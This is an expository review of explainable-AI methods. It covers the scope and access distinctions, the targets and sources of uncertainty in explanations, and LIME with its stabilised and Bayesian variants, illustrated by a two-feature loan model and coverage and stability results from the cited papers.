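# Local and global, model-agnostic and model-specific explanations, and the uncertainty that can be attached to them

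## The two distinctions, and what an explanation can be uncertain about

A machine-learning model is a function that a computer fits to examples. A bank might fit one to its past loan applications and then use it to estimate each new applicant's probability of approval. Many models have thousands or billions of parameters, and nobody can tell from the parameters why a particular input leads to a particular output. Explainable artificial intelligence, or XAI, is the research field that builds methods for finding out. It began in the 1980s, faded, and revived when deep learning made opaque models common.

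An explanation can be a ranking of input features, a heatmap laid over an image, a rule, or a small readable model that stands in for a large one. Most of these rest on estimates, which have errors, but explanations are often presented without mentioning them. *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (2026), a survey for people who work with simulations, warns that explanations may look "deceptively precise". Adding an error bar is the obvious remedy, but it is informative only if readers know which uncertainty it describes.

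### Scope and access

Local and global explanations differ in scope. A local explanation accounts for a model's prediction for one input, while a global explanation accounts for how the model behaves over a whole population of inputs.

The distinction of access concerns what a method needs from the model. A model-agnostic method only needs to send inputs and collect outputs, so it works on any model. *Methods Overview*, a chapter of Christoph Molnar's online textbook on interpretable machine learning, gives the common recipe: take a sample of data, change something in it, collect the model's predictions for the changed data, and aggregate. A model-specific method uses the internals of one type of model, such as the splits of a decision tree or the gradients of a neural network (the rates at which its output changes as each input changes). Each of the four combinations has a familiar member:

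| | Model-agnostic | Model-specific |
|---|---|---|
| Local | LIME: fits a small linear model to the big model's outputs around one input | Saliency map: uses a neural network's gradients to mark the pixels that mattered for one image |
| Global | Permutation feature importance: shuffles one feature's values and measures how much the model's error grows | Gini importance: adds up how much the splits on each feature sort the classes apart in a random forest |

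Everything in the table is post hoc, meaning that it is applied after training. The alternative is to make a model interpretable by design, by restricting the training algorithm to models simple enough to read, such as linear regressions or short decision trees. Post hoc methods can be used on these models too. *Taxonomy of Interpretability Methods*, from an older edition of the same textbook, points out that one can compute permutation importance for a decision tree. Scope also matters for readable models. *A Review of Taxonomies of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Methods* (Speith, 2022) observes that a very large decision tree may be too large to understand as a whole, even though one can still trace the path of a single case through it.

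### A loan model with two features

Suppose the bank's model has two yes/no features, high income ($I$) and an existing loan ($L$), with 1 for yes and 0 for no. The features are independent, and each is present in half of the applicants. The approval probability is

$$0.4 + 0.3\,I - 0.2\,L + 0.4\,I L$$

which is small enough to write out in full:

| | No existing loan | Existing loan |
|---|---|---|
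| Low income | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| High income | 0.7 | 0.9 |

An existing loan lowers approval by 0.2 for a low earner and raises it by 0.2 for a high earner, perhaps because a high earner's loan in good standing is a record of repayment. The average effect over all applicants is zero. A global explanation based on average effects therefore gives the loan no role, while a local explanation gives it a sizeable role for every applicant. Both explanations are true, but a low earner with a loan who reads only the global one will misunderstand what happened to their application.

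An explanation can also cover a group of applicants, rather than one applicant or everybody. For low earners, the average effect of a loan is −0.2. *Scope of Interpretability*, also from the older edition, describes two ways to get such a figure: treat the group as the complete dataset and apply a global method to it, or explain each member separately and average the results. Both give −0.2 here. When local results are averaged over the whole population, the answer depends on what one averages. The signed effects of a loan average to zero, while their sizes average to 0.2, so the "global importance" of an existing loan in this model can correctly be given as either zero or 0.2.

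### How well the categories hold up

*A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Schwalbe and Finzel, 2021) reviews more than 50 surveys of the field to merge their terms. Speith compared the taxonomies in eleven papers from 2019 to 2021 and found overarching agreement on the three distinctions above and on little else. Counterfactual explanations, which describe a change to the input that would flip the outcome, count as local explanations in one taxonomy and as example-based explanations in another. Among methods for neural networks, one taxonomy puts DeepLIFT under perturbation and Integrated Gradients under gradients, while another puts Integrated Gradients under perturbation and DeepLIFT under methods that exploit the network's structure.

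In *Shortcomings of Interpretability Taxonomies for Deep Neural Networks*, Søgaard (2021) examined ten taxonomies and judged each redundant, incomplete or inconsistent. Six methods appeared in more than one taxonomy, and four of them had conflicting labels. Søgaard also objected to the term "post hoc", because it means "after the prediction" for a local method and "after training" for a global one. *Categorical Foundations of Explainable AI* (2023) criticizes existing taxonomies more generally for resting mainly on subjective preferences.

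Papers define even basic terms differently. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, define interpretability as a property of a model, namely how far a human can predict, audit or modify its behaviour from its structure alone. They treat explanation as a broader category, and attribution as the narrow task of splitting one prediction into a contribution per feature. Saeed and Omlin (2021), in *Explainable AI (XAI)*, define interpretability as the degree to which an explanation makes sense to its audience, so the same model could score high with a statistician and low with an applicant.

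Scope and access are still useful for classifying explanation methods, as long as a method can belong to more than one category. *Methods Overview* gives an example of this overlap. In a linear regression, each feature's contribution to one prediction can be calculated as the feature value times its coefficient, minus the average of that product over the data. These contributions are the Shapley values of the features, which most people classify as a model-agnostic method. Someone who can only query the model gets the same numbers as someone with access to the coefficients.

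### A second meaning of "model-agnostic"

Statisticians sometimes use "model-agnostic" and "model-specific" in a different sense, which does not depend on how a method accesses the model. In *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (Whitehouse, Sawarni and Syrgkanis, 2026), a measure of importance is model-agnostic if it concerns the unknown process that generates the data, and model-specific if it concerns the predictions of a fitted model.

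Their subject is SHAP, a method that divides a prediction into one share per feature, and they define it both ways. The building block is the value of knowing a set $S$ of an applicant's features:

$$v_x(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[\hat\mu(x_S, X_{-S})\big] \quad\text{or}\quad v_x(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[\mu_0(x_S, X_{-S})\big]$$

The features in $S$ keep the applicant's own values, and the rest take values from the population. The $\hat\mu$ on the left is the fitted model, and $\mu_0(x) = \mathbb{E}[Y \mid X = x]$ on the right is the true average outcome among people with features $x$, which nobody knows. SHAP values that an outsider computes by querying the bank's model are thus model-agnostic in the access sense and model-specific in the statistical sense.

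The difference matters once one wants an interval. Whitehouse and colleagues show that if one substitutes the fitted model for $\mu_0$ and averages the powers of SHAP values over people, bias invalidates the usual normal approximation unless the model's error shrinks faster than $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of records. They call such rates unattainable and add correction terms. Below, "model-agnostic" has the access sense unless stated otherwise.

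### Three targets

The two senses differ because they have different targets. The target of an explanation is the exact quantity it has to report, and every interval is for some target. There are three main candidates for the target.

One possible target is the fitted model itself. An applicant who wants to contest a refusal cares only about the model that produced it, not about others the bank might have trained. For the loan model, the target is the change of −0.2 in the table when a low earner moves from "no loan" to "loan".

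An explanation can also be uncertain about the training procedure. *Statistical Inference for Explainable Boosting Machines* (2026) considers how much a prediction would change if a model of the same design were retrained on a newly collected dataset. The explanation could change too, and the next version of the loan model might give −0.15.

The last is the world, here the actual relation between income, debt and approval in the process that generated the bank's records. Molnar, Freiesleben and colleagues (2023), in *Relating the Partial Dependence Plot and Permutation Feature Importance*, gave the three targets formal definitions for two global methods, and Golchian and Wright (2025), in *Imputation Uncertainty in Interpretable Machine Learning Methods*, extended the scheme to SHAP. Write $\Psi_{\hat f}$ for an explanation of the fitted model $\hat f$, and $\Psi_f$ for the same explanation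 of the true function $f$. Over the distribution $F$ of models that the training procedure can produce,

$$\mathbb{E}_F\big[(\Psi_{\hat f} - \Psi_f)^2\big] = \big(\mathbb{E}_F[\Psi_{\hat f}] - \Psi_f\big)^2 + \mathrm{Var}_F[\Psi_{\hat f}]$$

The last term is variance, and one can estimate it by retraining. The squared term before it is bias, which cannot be estimated this way because $f$ is unknown. Suppose the true effect of an existing loan is to raise approval by 0.3 for high earners, but the bank's procedure penalises complicated models and produces an effect of 0.2 on average. Then a hundred retrained models will cluster around 0.2, and an interval built from them will exclude the true value of 0.3.

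Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues (2022), in *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning*, argue that research on explanation regularly conflates auditing a model with learning about the world. They illustrate the difference with a fictional researcher who studies Portuguese pupils. Her linear model associates each extra point in the Portuguese grade with 0.77 of a point in mathematics. If the model's assumptions hold, that coefficient directly describes pupils. She then trains a neural network on all available features, and the mean squared error on test data falls from 16.0 to 8.9, but none of the network's weights corresponds to anything in a school. To learn about pupils from the network, she has to study its behaviour as a whole, and she needs an argument that this behaviour matches the world.

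### Where the error comes from

Computation error is the variation, caused by sampling, between runs of an explanation method on the same model and input. Suppose an analyst estimates the average effect of a loan by drawing $n$ applicants at random and switching $L$ from 0 to 1 for each. Every draw gives +0.2 or −0.2 with equal chance, so the standard error is $0.2/\sqrt{n}$, which is 0.02 for a hundred applicants and 0.002 for ten thousand. Drawing more applicants reduces the error and requires only more computing time.

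Surrogate misfit is the gap between a simple stand-in model and the model it is meant to explain. The best additive stand-in for the loan model, with one term for each feature and no interaction, is $0.3 + 0.5\,I$. It has no term for existing loans, and it is wrong by 0.1 in every cell of the table. More queries would make the estimates of these coefficients more precise but would not reduce the 0.1 error.

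Refitting variance is how much an explanation changes when someone retrains the model on new data or with a new random seed. If the retrained loan model has an interaction term of 0.3 instead of 0.4, the effect of a loan for high earners drops from 0.2 to 0.1, and the average effect drops from 0 to −0.05.

Many methods have to simulate not knowing a feature, and the missing-feature rule is their convention for doing so. Suppose the loan model has to make a prediction for a high earner whose loan status is unknown. The marginal rule takes loan status from applicants in general, half of whom have a loan, and gives (0.7 + 0.9)/2 = 0.8. The conditional rule takes it from other high earners, which also gives 0.8 if the features are independent. But if 80% of high earners and 20% of low earners had loans, the marginal answer would stay at 0.8 and the conditional answer would rise to 0.86. Sarpong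 and Commey state that the two rules agree only when the features are independent, and conclude that no method of feature attribution is free of assumptions.

Neither rule is always right. The marginal rule, as *ExplainerPFN* (2026) notes, queries the model on combinations of features that never occur, such as Molnar and colleagues' example of a person two metres tall who weighs four kilograms. The conditional rule inherits any errors in the estimated dependence between features. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) argues that the choice depends on purpose. Loan applicants want to know why the model made its prediction, which favours the marginal rule, while biologists looking for real relationships are better served by the conditional one. This seems right, and it makes the choice of rule more a choice of what to estimate than a source of noise. An interval computed after fixing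 the rule cannot account for that choice.

Missing data adds another source of error when an explanation of a model is used to draw conclusions about the world. Golchian and Wright took records of 1,599 red wines, deleted 40% of the values, and replaced them with column averages. Prediction error rose modestly, from 0.41 to 0.48, but the apparent importance of alcohol, the top feature, fell drastically. In their simulations, filling in missing values only once made intervals too narrow. In most cases, only filling them in many times and pooling the results brought the intervals close to their stated reliability.

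| Target | What separates an estimate from it |
|---|---|
| This fitted model | Computation error; surrogate misfit, if the method uses a stand-in |
| The training procedure | The same, plus refitting variance |
| The world | All of these, plus bias in the learned model and flaws in the data |

Knowing the source of an explanation's instability matters to anyone who wants to fix it, because more sampling reduces computation error but doesn't help when the model's output changes sharply between similar inputs. *Measuring the Fragility of Trust* (2026), which proposes a stability score for explanations in business software, argues that a practitioner who sees an unstable explanation has no use for knowing whether the model or the explanation method caused it. That is reasonable if the score serves only as a warning. The paper's 95% intervals also show how easily a reader can mistake what an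 interval describes. They come from 10,000 resamples and are narrow, but they apply to the average score over 100 cases, not to any individual customer's explanation.

### Confidence intervals and credible intervals

A 95% confidence interval comes from a procedure that, if its assumptions hold, produces intervals containing the true value in 95% of many repeated samples. The researcher with the Portuguese pupils gets an interval of 0.63 to 0.91 around her slope estimate of 0.77. This does not mean that the true slope has a 95% probability of lying between those two numbers. A 95% credible interval, which comes from Bayesian statistics, does give such a probability. The researcher would start with a prior distribution over the unknown quantity, update it on the data, and report a range that holds 95% of the resulting probability. The reliability of that range depends on the prior and the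 model.

Coverage is the share of cases in which intervals contain their target, and researchers can measure it in simulations where they know the truth. It can be very poor when the target is a fact about the world. *FADO* (2026) estimates causal explanations with a pretrained network and tests its intervals on simulated causal systems. The intervals come from bootstrapping, which means recomputing the estimate on resampled data. For features that were true causes, nominal 95% intervals contained the true value 83% of the time in linear systems where the data could determine the causal effect, but only 25% of the time in linear systems where the data could not. Resampling the same records cannot reveal that they are compatible with several causal accounts. In every setting, wider intervals still went with larger errors, with a rank correlation of at least 0.66, so someone could use the widths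 to decide which estimates to distrust most, but not as literal bounds.

### Uncertain explanations, uncertain predictions

Predictive uncertainty is uncertainty about the prediction itself, and it is easy to confuse with uncertainty about an explanation. The loan model gives a low earner with an existing loan a 0.2 chance of approval. Even if 0.2 is exactly right, we don't know whether this applicant will be approved. The 0.2 may also be wrong, particularly if the bank has seen few such applicants. Whether the existing loan lowered the figure by 0.2 is a question about the explanation, and we can answer it with certainty because we can see the model's formula.

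Conversely, a stable explanation can mislead because the prediction it explains is unreliable. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) makes this point about LIME, which works from the model's point prediction and ignores its uncertainty, so a neat explanation may give false confidence in an unreliable prediction.

An explanation can also address the model's uncertainty by showing which features make the model more or less sure. *Unveil Sources of Uncertainty* (2025) examines how much each feature contributes to prediction intervals. In the loan model, a yes/no outcome with probability $p$ has variance $p(1-p)$. An existing loan lowers this variance from 0.24 to 0.16 for a low earner and from 0.21 to 0.09 for a high earner. So an existing loan makes outcomes more predictable for everyone, even though it has no average effect on approval.

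The literature does not always separate variability that comes from the model from variability that comes from the explanation method. Sokol, Thies and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification as a Principled Foundation for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, complain that common definitions of explanation uncertainty combine the two. For a long time the subject attracted little interest. Saeed and Omlin catalogued the open challenges named in 58 papers, most of them surveys, and list only two papers that named "communicating uncertainties".

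### Faithfulness, usability and the usual claims

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation describes what the model does. It is hard to measure because the correct explanation is rarely known. *AttributionLab* (2023) avoids this problem by designing both the data and the network. The network must be designed too because a trained one can reach perfect accuracy without using the features its makers intended. The loan model is a toy example of the same approach.

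Søgaard argues that only global methods can be unfaithful, because a global method fits parameters to a sample and the fit can be poor, whereas a local method only reads off a quantity that people may then misinterpret. This argument works for gradients but not for LIME, which Søgaard classifies as local even though it also fits a small model and can fit it badly.

Usability is how well the intended reader can understand an explanation and act on it. It can conflict with faithfulness. The four-cell table describes the loan model completely and exactly, and anyone can use it. With thirty yes/no features, the same kind of table would be just as faithful, but it would have more than a billion cells and be too large to read.

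Textbooks and surveys list standard advantages and drawbacks for each choice. They describe model-agnostic methods as flexible, because one can change the model and keep the explanation method, and model-specific methods as giving insight into the model itself. Local explanations may be more accurate than global ones because models behave more simply over a small range of inputs. *Scope of Interpretability* gives the example of the price of flats, which may depend nonlinearly on size overall but change almost linearly around a particular flat of 100 square metres. Speith reports the common assumption that models interpretable by design are less accurate, and notes that the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin rejects it for most problems, given enough time and expertise.

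The sharpest disagreement is over post hoc methods. Sokol and colleagues hold that these work independently of the model and so cannot accurately capture how it reaches its predictions, whereas interpretable models are reliable but often readable only by experts. *Methods Overview* accepts post hoc methods that report raw predictions for changed inputs, but questions the use of LIME and SHAP for high-stakes justifications because they are themselves a kind of model on top of the model. The loan example supports this more selective view, at least on a small scale, because switching $L$ for one applicant and querying the model twice is post hoc and model-agnostic, and it gives the exact effect of that switch on the prediction. It is an open question whether explanations this clear are possible for models with hundreds of dependent features. It is also an open question whether people affected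 by a decision want local explanations and regulators want global ones. Speith reports this as a belief held by other researchers, and it sounds plausible, but he cites no data on users to support it.

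## LIME: a local explanation of any model

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) fits a small linear model around one input. Marco Tulio Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin introduced it in 2016. *Green LIME* (Stadler, Müller and Harman, 2025) reports that by December 2024 more than 1,000 articles had the method's full name in their title, keywords or abstract.

LIME's linear model only approximates the model it explains, so its explanations have surrogate misfit as well as computation error. Most attempts to attach uncertainty to LIME address the computation error.

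### From one prediction to a list of coefficients

For a table of numerical data, LIME takes five steps:

1. It generates artificial inputs around the original one by adding random noise to each feature, scaled to that feature's spread in the training data. It treats features as independent, so some of these inputs may be unrealistic.
2. It queries the model for its output at every artificial input.
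3. It gives each artificial input $z$ a weight $\pi_x(z)$ between 0 and 1, which falls with the distance $D$ from the original input $x$. The usual formula is $\pi_x(z) = \exp(-D(x,z)^2/2\kappa^2)$, where the kernel width $\kappa$ sets the size of the neighbourhood.
4. It selects a few features and fits a linear model to the outputs, with close inputs counting for more.
5. It reports that model's coefficients as the importance of each feature.

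The fit in step 4 is weighted least squares. If $f(z)$ is the model's output and $\phi$ holds one coefficient per feature, LIME solves

$$\hat\phi = \arg\min_\phi \sum_z \pi_x(z)\,\big[f(z) - \phi^\top z\big]^2$$

usually with a small penalty that pulls the coefficients towards zero. For images, the features are superpixels, which are patches of similar neighbouring pixels. LIME replaces random patches with a neutral filler, and each coefficient estimates how much a patch adds to the probability of the predicted class.

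The loan model from the previous section has only four possible inputs, so one can run LIME on it without any sampling. Take the low earner with an existing loan, whose approval probability is 0.2. Having the loan changes that probability by exactly −0.2. Let an applicant who differs in one feature have weight $w$, and the applicant who differs in both have weight $w^2$. Without a penalty, the weighted fit then gives the loan a coefficient of

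$$-0.2 \times \frac{1-w}{1+w}$$

| Weight $w$ of an applicant who differs in one feature | LIME's coefficient for the loan | Surrogate's approval probability (the model's is 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.16 | 0.20 |
| 0.25 | −0.12 | 0.22 |
| 0.64 (LIME's default width) | −0.04 | 0.26 |
| 1 (everyone counts equally) | 0 | 0.30 |

LIME's default width is $0.75\sqrt{d}$ for $d$ features. In this example, that width gives a coefficient about a fifth the size of the loan's actual effect on this applicant, because the neighbourhood includes high earners, whom a loan helps, and the benefit to them cancels most of the harm to low earners. With the widest neighbourhood, the coefficient equals the global average effect, which is zero.

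### Different answers from the same question

With realistic numbers of features, LIME has to sample artificial inputs, so repeated runs can disagree. Zhou, Hooker and Wang (2021) measured this in *S-LIME*, using medical records of 569 breast tumours with 30 features each. They trained a random forest of 500 trees, which classified about 95% of the test cases correctly. They then ran LIME 100 times on one randomly chosen test case, each time using 1,000 artificial inputs and keeping the top five features. Only three features appeared consistently, and their order varied.

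They also compared runs with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of features two lists share by the number that appear in either. Identical lists score 1. For 20 runs on one test case, the average was 0.61 for the top feature alone and 0.59 for the top five. The averages were higher across 50 tumour cases, at 0.90 and 0.80. They were much lower, at 0.54 and 0.34 over 50 patients, for a neural network that predicted sepsis from 24 hourly readings of 25 variables, which LIME treats as 600 separate features. A doctor who ran LIME twice on such a patient could easily get two different top features for the same prediction.

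LIME's method of selecting features causes part of the problem. It often uses LASSO, a form of regression that sets most coefficients to zero, and picks features in the order they enter the model. Zhou and colleagues tried LASSO on a noiseless formula, $x_1 + 0.75x_2 + 0.7x_3$, with 1,000 random inputs. In about 20% of runs, $x_3$ entered before $x_2$. A linear surrogate can match this formula perfectly, so the wrong order came entirely from sampling.

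S-LIME, their stabilised version, decides how many samples to draw by testing each selection. At every step LASSO adds the feature that correlates most strongly with whatever the surrogate has not yet explained. Call the two highest correlations $\hat c_1$ and $\hat c_2$. By the central limit theorem, the gap between them varies approximately normally from sample to sample, so S-LIME can estimate whether a fresh sample would keep the same order. It accepts the leading feature if

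$$\hat c_1 - \hat c_2 > Z_\alpha\sqrt{\frac{2\hat v}{n}}$$

where $n$ is the number of samples, $\hat v$ is the estimated variance of a single sample's contribution to the gap, and $Z_\alpha$ is the cut-off for the chosen confidence level (1.645 for 95%). The factor of 2 is there because both the present sample and the imagined repeat are random. If the gap is too small, S-LIME increases the sample to

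$$n' = n\left(\frac{Z_\alpha}{Z_{\text{observed}}}\right)^2$$

and starts again. With 1,000 samples and an observed value of 0.8, for instance, it would ask for about 4,200.

When two features matter equally, the test may never succeed, so S-LIME needs a cap on the number of samples. With a cap of 10,000, the tumour case scored a perfect 1 for the first four positions and 0.85 for the fifth, where two features had nearly the same local effect. The sepsis model needed a cap of 100,000. Zhou and colleagues present S-LIME only as a remedy for sampling variation, and they warn that a linear model with a few features may not suit a network trained on time series.

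More queries are not always the best remedy for instability. Tan, Tian and Li (2023), in *GLIME*, traced much of LIME's instability on images to its default kernel width of 0.25. LIME replaces about half of the superpixels in a typical sample. At that width, an image with 10 of its 20 superpixels replaced has a weight of about $10^{-70}$, and an image with only one replaced has a weight of about $10^{-7}$. Almost all samples therefore have negligible weight, so the penalty dominates the fit and pulls the coefficients towards zero. Even with more than 2,000 samples, the Jaccard index was about 0.4, and the surrogate explained almost none of the variation in the model's outputs.

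GLIME-Binomial reduces LIME's instability by sampling close to the original image and weighting all samples equally. It was stable after 200 to 400 samples. Since it converges to the same explanation as LIME, LIME's extra instability was entirely computation error.

Another approach is to bring in outside information. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *BayLIME*, start from a prior estimate $\mu_0$ of the coefficients, taken for example from explanations of similar inputs or from another explanation method. In the simplest case, with one feature and equal weights, the result is

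$$p\,\mu_0 + (1-p)\,\hat\beta, \qquad p = \frac{\lambda}{\lambda + m}$$

where $\hat\beta$ is the estimate from the new queries, $\lambda$ is the number of samples the prior is worth, and $m$ is the number the new queries are worth, which is their count multiplied by their weight and their precision. This helps when queries are slow. For one image classifier, a 20-second limit allowed only about 100 queries, and three runs of ordinary LIME gave visibly different explanations of the same photograph of a dog. But if the prior is worth 300 samples and the new queries are worth 100, three quarters of every answer is the same by construction. Agreement between such runs is weak evidence that the explanation is accurate.

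### BayesLIME

BayesLIME, despite the similar name, has a different purpose, which is to report how uncertain LIME's coefficients are. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020), in *Reliable Post hoc Explanations*, treat the surrogate as a Bayesian regression:

$$f(z) = \phi^\top z + \epsilon, \qquad \epsilon \sim \mathcal{N}\!\left(0, \frac{\sigma^2}{\pi_x(z)}\right)$$

The error $\epsilon$ is the difference between the surrogate and the model. Its variance is $\sigma^2$ divided by the proximity weight, so large errors are more probable far from the original input than near it. The priors are $\phi \mid \sigma^2 \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$ and $\sigma^2 \sim \text{Inv-}\chi^2(n_0, \sigma_0^2)$, with $n_0$ and $\sigma_0^2$ set to $10^{-6}$ so that the prior on $\sigma^2$ has almost no influence.

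Let $Z$ be the matrix of $N$ artificial inputs, $Y$ the model's outputs for them, and $W$ the diagonal matrix of weights. The posterior for the coefficients is

$$\phi \mid \sigma^2, Z, Y \sim \mathcal{N}(\hat\phi,\, V\sigma^2), \qquad V = (Z^\top W Z + I)^{-1}, \qquad \hat\phi = V Z^\top W Y$$

The posterior for the error variance $\sigma^2$ is a scaled inverse chi-squared distribution. Since the prior on the error counts for so little, this distribution has about $N$ degrees of freedom, and its scale is approximately

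$$s^2 = \frac{1}{N}\Big[(Y - Z\hat\phi)^\top W (Y - Z\hat\phi) + \hat\phi^\top\hat\phi\Big]$$

The centre $\hat\phi$ is the solution that penalised LIME would give for the same samples. BayesLIME therefore keeps the same explanation and adds two measures of uncertainty. One is a credible interval for each coefficient, and the other is the distribution of $\epsilon$, which describes how badly the surrogate fits. Slack and colleagues summarise this distribution by its density at zero, written $P(\epsilon = 0)$, and treat a high value as a sign of a good explanation.

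For features that are switched on or off at random, the diagonal entries of $V$ are approximately $4/(\bar\pi N)$, where $\bar\pi$ is the average weight. As the number of samples $N$ grows, these entries go to zero, and so do the widths of the intervals for the coefficients. The error variance instead converges to the squared misfit of the best local linear model, which is surrogate misfit in the sense of the previous section.

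The model always gives the same output for the same input, so $\epsilon$ is not measurement noise. Stadler and colleagues point out that, for LIME in general, the only error in approximating a deterministic function is the bias from using the wrong kind of function. BayesLIME treats that bias as random scatter. This assumption is convenient, but experiments are needed to determine whether it gives reliable intervals.

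Slack and colleagues tested it by computing 95% intervals from 100 perturbations and counting how often they contained the "true" coefficients:

| Data | Coverage of BayesLIME's 95% intervals |
|---|---|
| COMPAS (criminal records, used to predict rearrest) | 95.5% |
| German Credit (loan applications) | 96.9% |
| MNIST (handwritten digits, seven classes) | 95.2% to 97.2% |
| ImageNet (photographs, four classes) | 91.4% to 94.8% |

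These are good results, but the "true" feature importances used to test them are themselves estimates. Nobody knows the correct importances for a random forest or a neural network, so the researchers ran the same method with 10,000 perturbations and treated its answer as the truth. This reference has the same linear form and kernel width as the explanation under test. The table therefore shows that BayesLIME can use 100 queries to predict the estimate it would reach with 10,000, but not whether that estimate describes the model well. The good coverage also depends on a weak prior. In a test on one digit, strong priors pushed coverage as low as 72% or as high as 100%.

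### How many more queries?

Because the intervals shrink predictably, Slack and colleagues can estimate how many further queries a user needs. After $S$ initial samples with weighted squared error $s_S^2$ and average weight $\bar\pi_S$, the number still to go is

$$G = \frac{4 s_S^2}{\bar\pi_S \times \big[W/\Phi^{-1}(\alpha)\big]^2} - S$$

where $W$ is now the desired width of the interval and $\Phi^{-1}(\alpha)$ is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With a squared error of 0.2, an average weight of 0.5, $W = 0.1$ and 200 initial samples,

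$$G = \frac{4 \times 0.2}{0.5 \times (0.1/1.96)^2} - 200 \approx 615 - 200 = 415$$

The paper describes $W$ as the full width of the interval, but in the formula it is the half-width. The formula sets $W/1.96$ equal to one standard deviation, so $W = 0.1$ gives an interval of plus or minus 0.1, which is 0.2 wide. A full width of 0.1 requires $W = 0.05$, which raises the number of further queries to about 2,260.

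The example also shows that a narrow interval does not guarantee a good fit. For outputs between 0 and 1, a squared error of 0.2 is a very poor fit, yet a few hundred more queries would still produce a narrow interval. In the paper's tests on images of the digit 4, the number of queries required varied from 200 to 20,000, depending on the image and the desired precision.

### What a narrow interval says about the model

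Suppose an analyst applies BayesLIME to the low earner with a loan, using the neighbourhood with $w = 0.25$. As the sample grows, the interval narrows around −0.12, the coefficient of the best weighted linear fit. The loan's exact effect is −0.2, so the interval eventually excludes it, and more queries won't correct this. The interval is valid for the coefficient, but the analyst would be wrong to read it as an interval for the loan's effect.

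In this example the error term $\sigma$ settles at 0.04 instead of zero, so a reader who looks at both measures knows that the surrogate is imperfect. But the reader can't tell from $\sigma$ that the loan coefficient is off by 0.08, or in which direction.

Narrow intervals can still be informative when a linear surrogate is suitable. Slack and colleagues built a function of two variables that is linear in each quadrant of the plane, so they knew the correct coefficients. Explanations with narrower intervals were closer to these coefficients. They acknowledge that BayesLIME may fail, as LIME does, where the model is highly non-linear.

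An average measure of misfit can also hide large errors near the explained input, where they matter most. In *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, Burger (2026) trained a neural network to separate two interlocking crescents of points and fitted logistic surrogates around 50 inputs where the network was almost undecided. The squared difference between surrogate and network averaged 0.054 over the whole neighbourhood, but 0.109 within a distance of 0.3 from the explained input, because only 4.3% of the samples fell that close. At the explained inputs, the surrogates differed from the network by 0.19 on average. Burger chose difficult inputs and fitted the surrogates directly instead of running LIME, so these figures aren't typical error rates, but they show that one should check the fit at the input itself, which takes a single query.

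### A test with people

Slack and colleagues also ran a study with 31 students and researchers with computer science backgrounds. They took 15 digit images that a network had classified correctly and generated explanations using from about 3 to 3,000 perturbations. For each image they chose one LIME explanation, by its fit to the model, and one BayesLIME explanation, by $P(\epsilon = 0)$. They hid the parts of the digit that each explanation ranked most important and asked participants to name the digit. If an explanation had found the informative parts, the digit should have been harder to recognise.

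Participants made errors on 25.7% of the images masked with LIME and 30.7% of those masked with BayesLIME (one-tailed p = 0.028), which slightly favours BayesLIME. With the reported standard error of 0.003, a five-point difference would be far more significant than this p-value indicates, so at least one of the figures is probably wrong.

Even at face value, the study cannot show whether people understand a credible interval or make better decisions with one, because it compared two rules for choosing an explanation and participants had no intervals to interpret. It also measured which parts of a digit people need, and the network may rely on different parts.

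### Better queries and more flexible surrogates

Recent work has made LIME more stable and reduced the number of queries it needs. Stadler and colleagues use the statistical theory of experimental design to choose the most informative queries. In an example with one feature, these lie on either side of the original input. With only ten queries per explanation, their version had a lower average error than LIME at ten of eleven test points.

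*Informative Perturbation Selection for Uncertainty-Aware Post-hoc Explanations* (Chugh, Prasad and Shah, 2026) proposes EAGLE, which builds on BayesLIME. EAGLE queries the model on the candidate inputs with the highest value of $\pi_x(z)\, z^\top V z$, which favours inputs that are close to the original and informative about uncertain coefficients. BayesLIME's own selection rule, focused sampling, ignores how close a candidate is to the original. EAGLE needed 22% to 38% fewer queries than BayesLIME to reach the same overall precision.

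Their comparison also corrects an impression that the earlier work might leave. Slack and colleagues had reported that their Bayesian methods were 53% more stable on average than the originals, measured by how much explanations change between similar inputs. Chugh and colleagues instead ran each method repeatedly on the same input and compared the top five features:

| Average Jaccard index between runs | LIME | BayesLIME | EAGLE |
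|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| German Credit | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.78 |
| Adult (census records) | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.82 |
| MNIST | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| ImageNet | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.83 |

On tabular data, BayesLIME was no more reproducible than LIME. This is to be expected, because adding an interval to an estimate does not make the estimate vary less. BayesLIME and EAGLE were also much slower than LIME. With 500 queries on COMPAS, an explanation took 15 seconds with BayesLIME and 8 with EAGLE, compared with 0.1 with LIME. EAGLE's theoretical guarantees rely on the model being linear around the input, so they do not cover errors that arise when the linear surrogate fits the model poorly.

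Other researchers have tried to reduce the misfit by replacing the linear model. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) describes the choice of surrogate as the main focus of work on LIME variants, and uses a tree-shaped neural network. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025) combines a nonlinear regression with sampling from a small ball around the input. At LIME's default width, this method had significantly lower error than LIME for three types of classifier on two datasets. A surrogate with an interaction term would fit the loan model perfectly at any width. However, a flexible surrogate is harder to use because it no longer gives the reader one number per feature.

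### The width of the neighbourhood

LIME users have to choose a kernel width, and the choice can change the explanation completely. Zhang, Song and colleagues (2019) showed this in *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* using artificial data with eight features. A decision tree divided the data into six regions using the first three features, and a different set of three features determined the outcome in each region. They trained a random forest on the data and ran LIME 100 times on one point from each region. LIME mostly picked the features that divided the regions, even where other features mattered locally. When they drew the samples for one point from a range ten times narrower, LIME picked the three features that mattered there.

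Both answers describe the forest's real behaviour, but at different scales. A user who asked for a local explanation and kept the default width would get a nearly global one, as the loan applicant did. Stadler and colleagues likewise found the default much too wide in their one-feature example, where a width near 0.25 was reasonable. They also found cases where more samples made the fit worse, which they attribute to a badly chosen neighbourhood.

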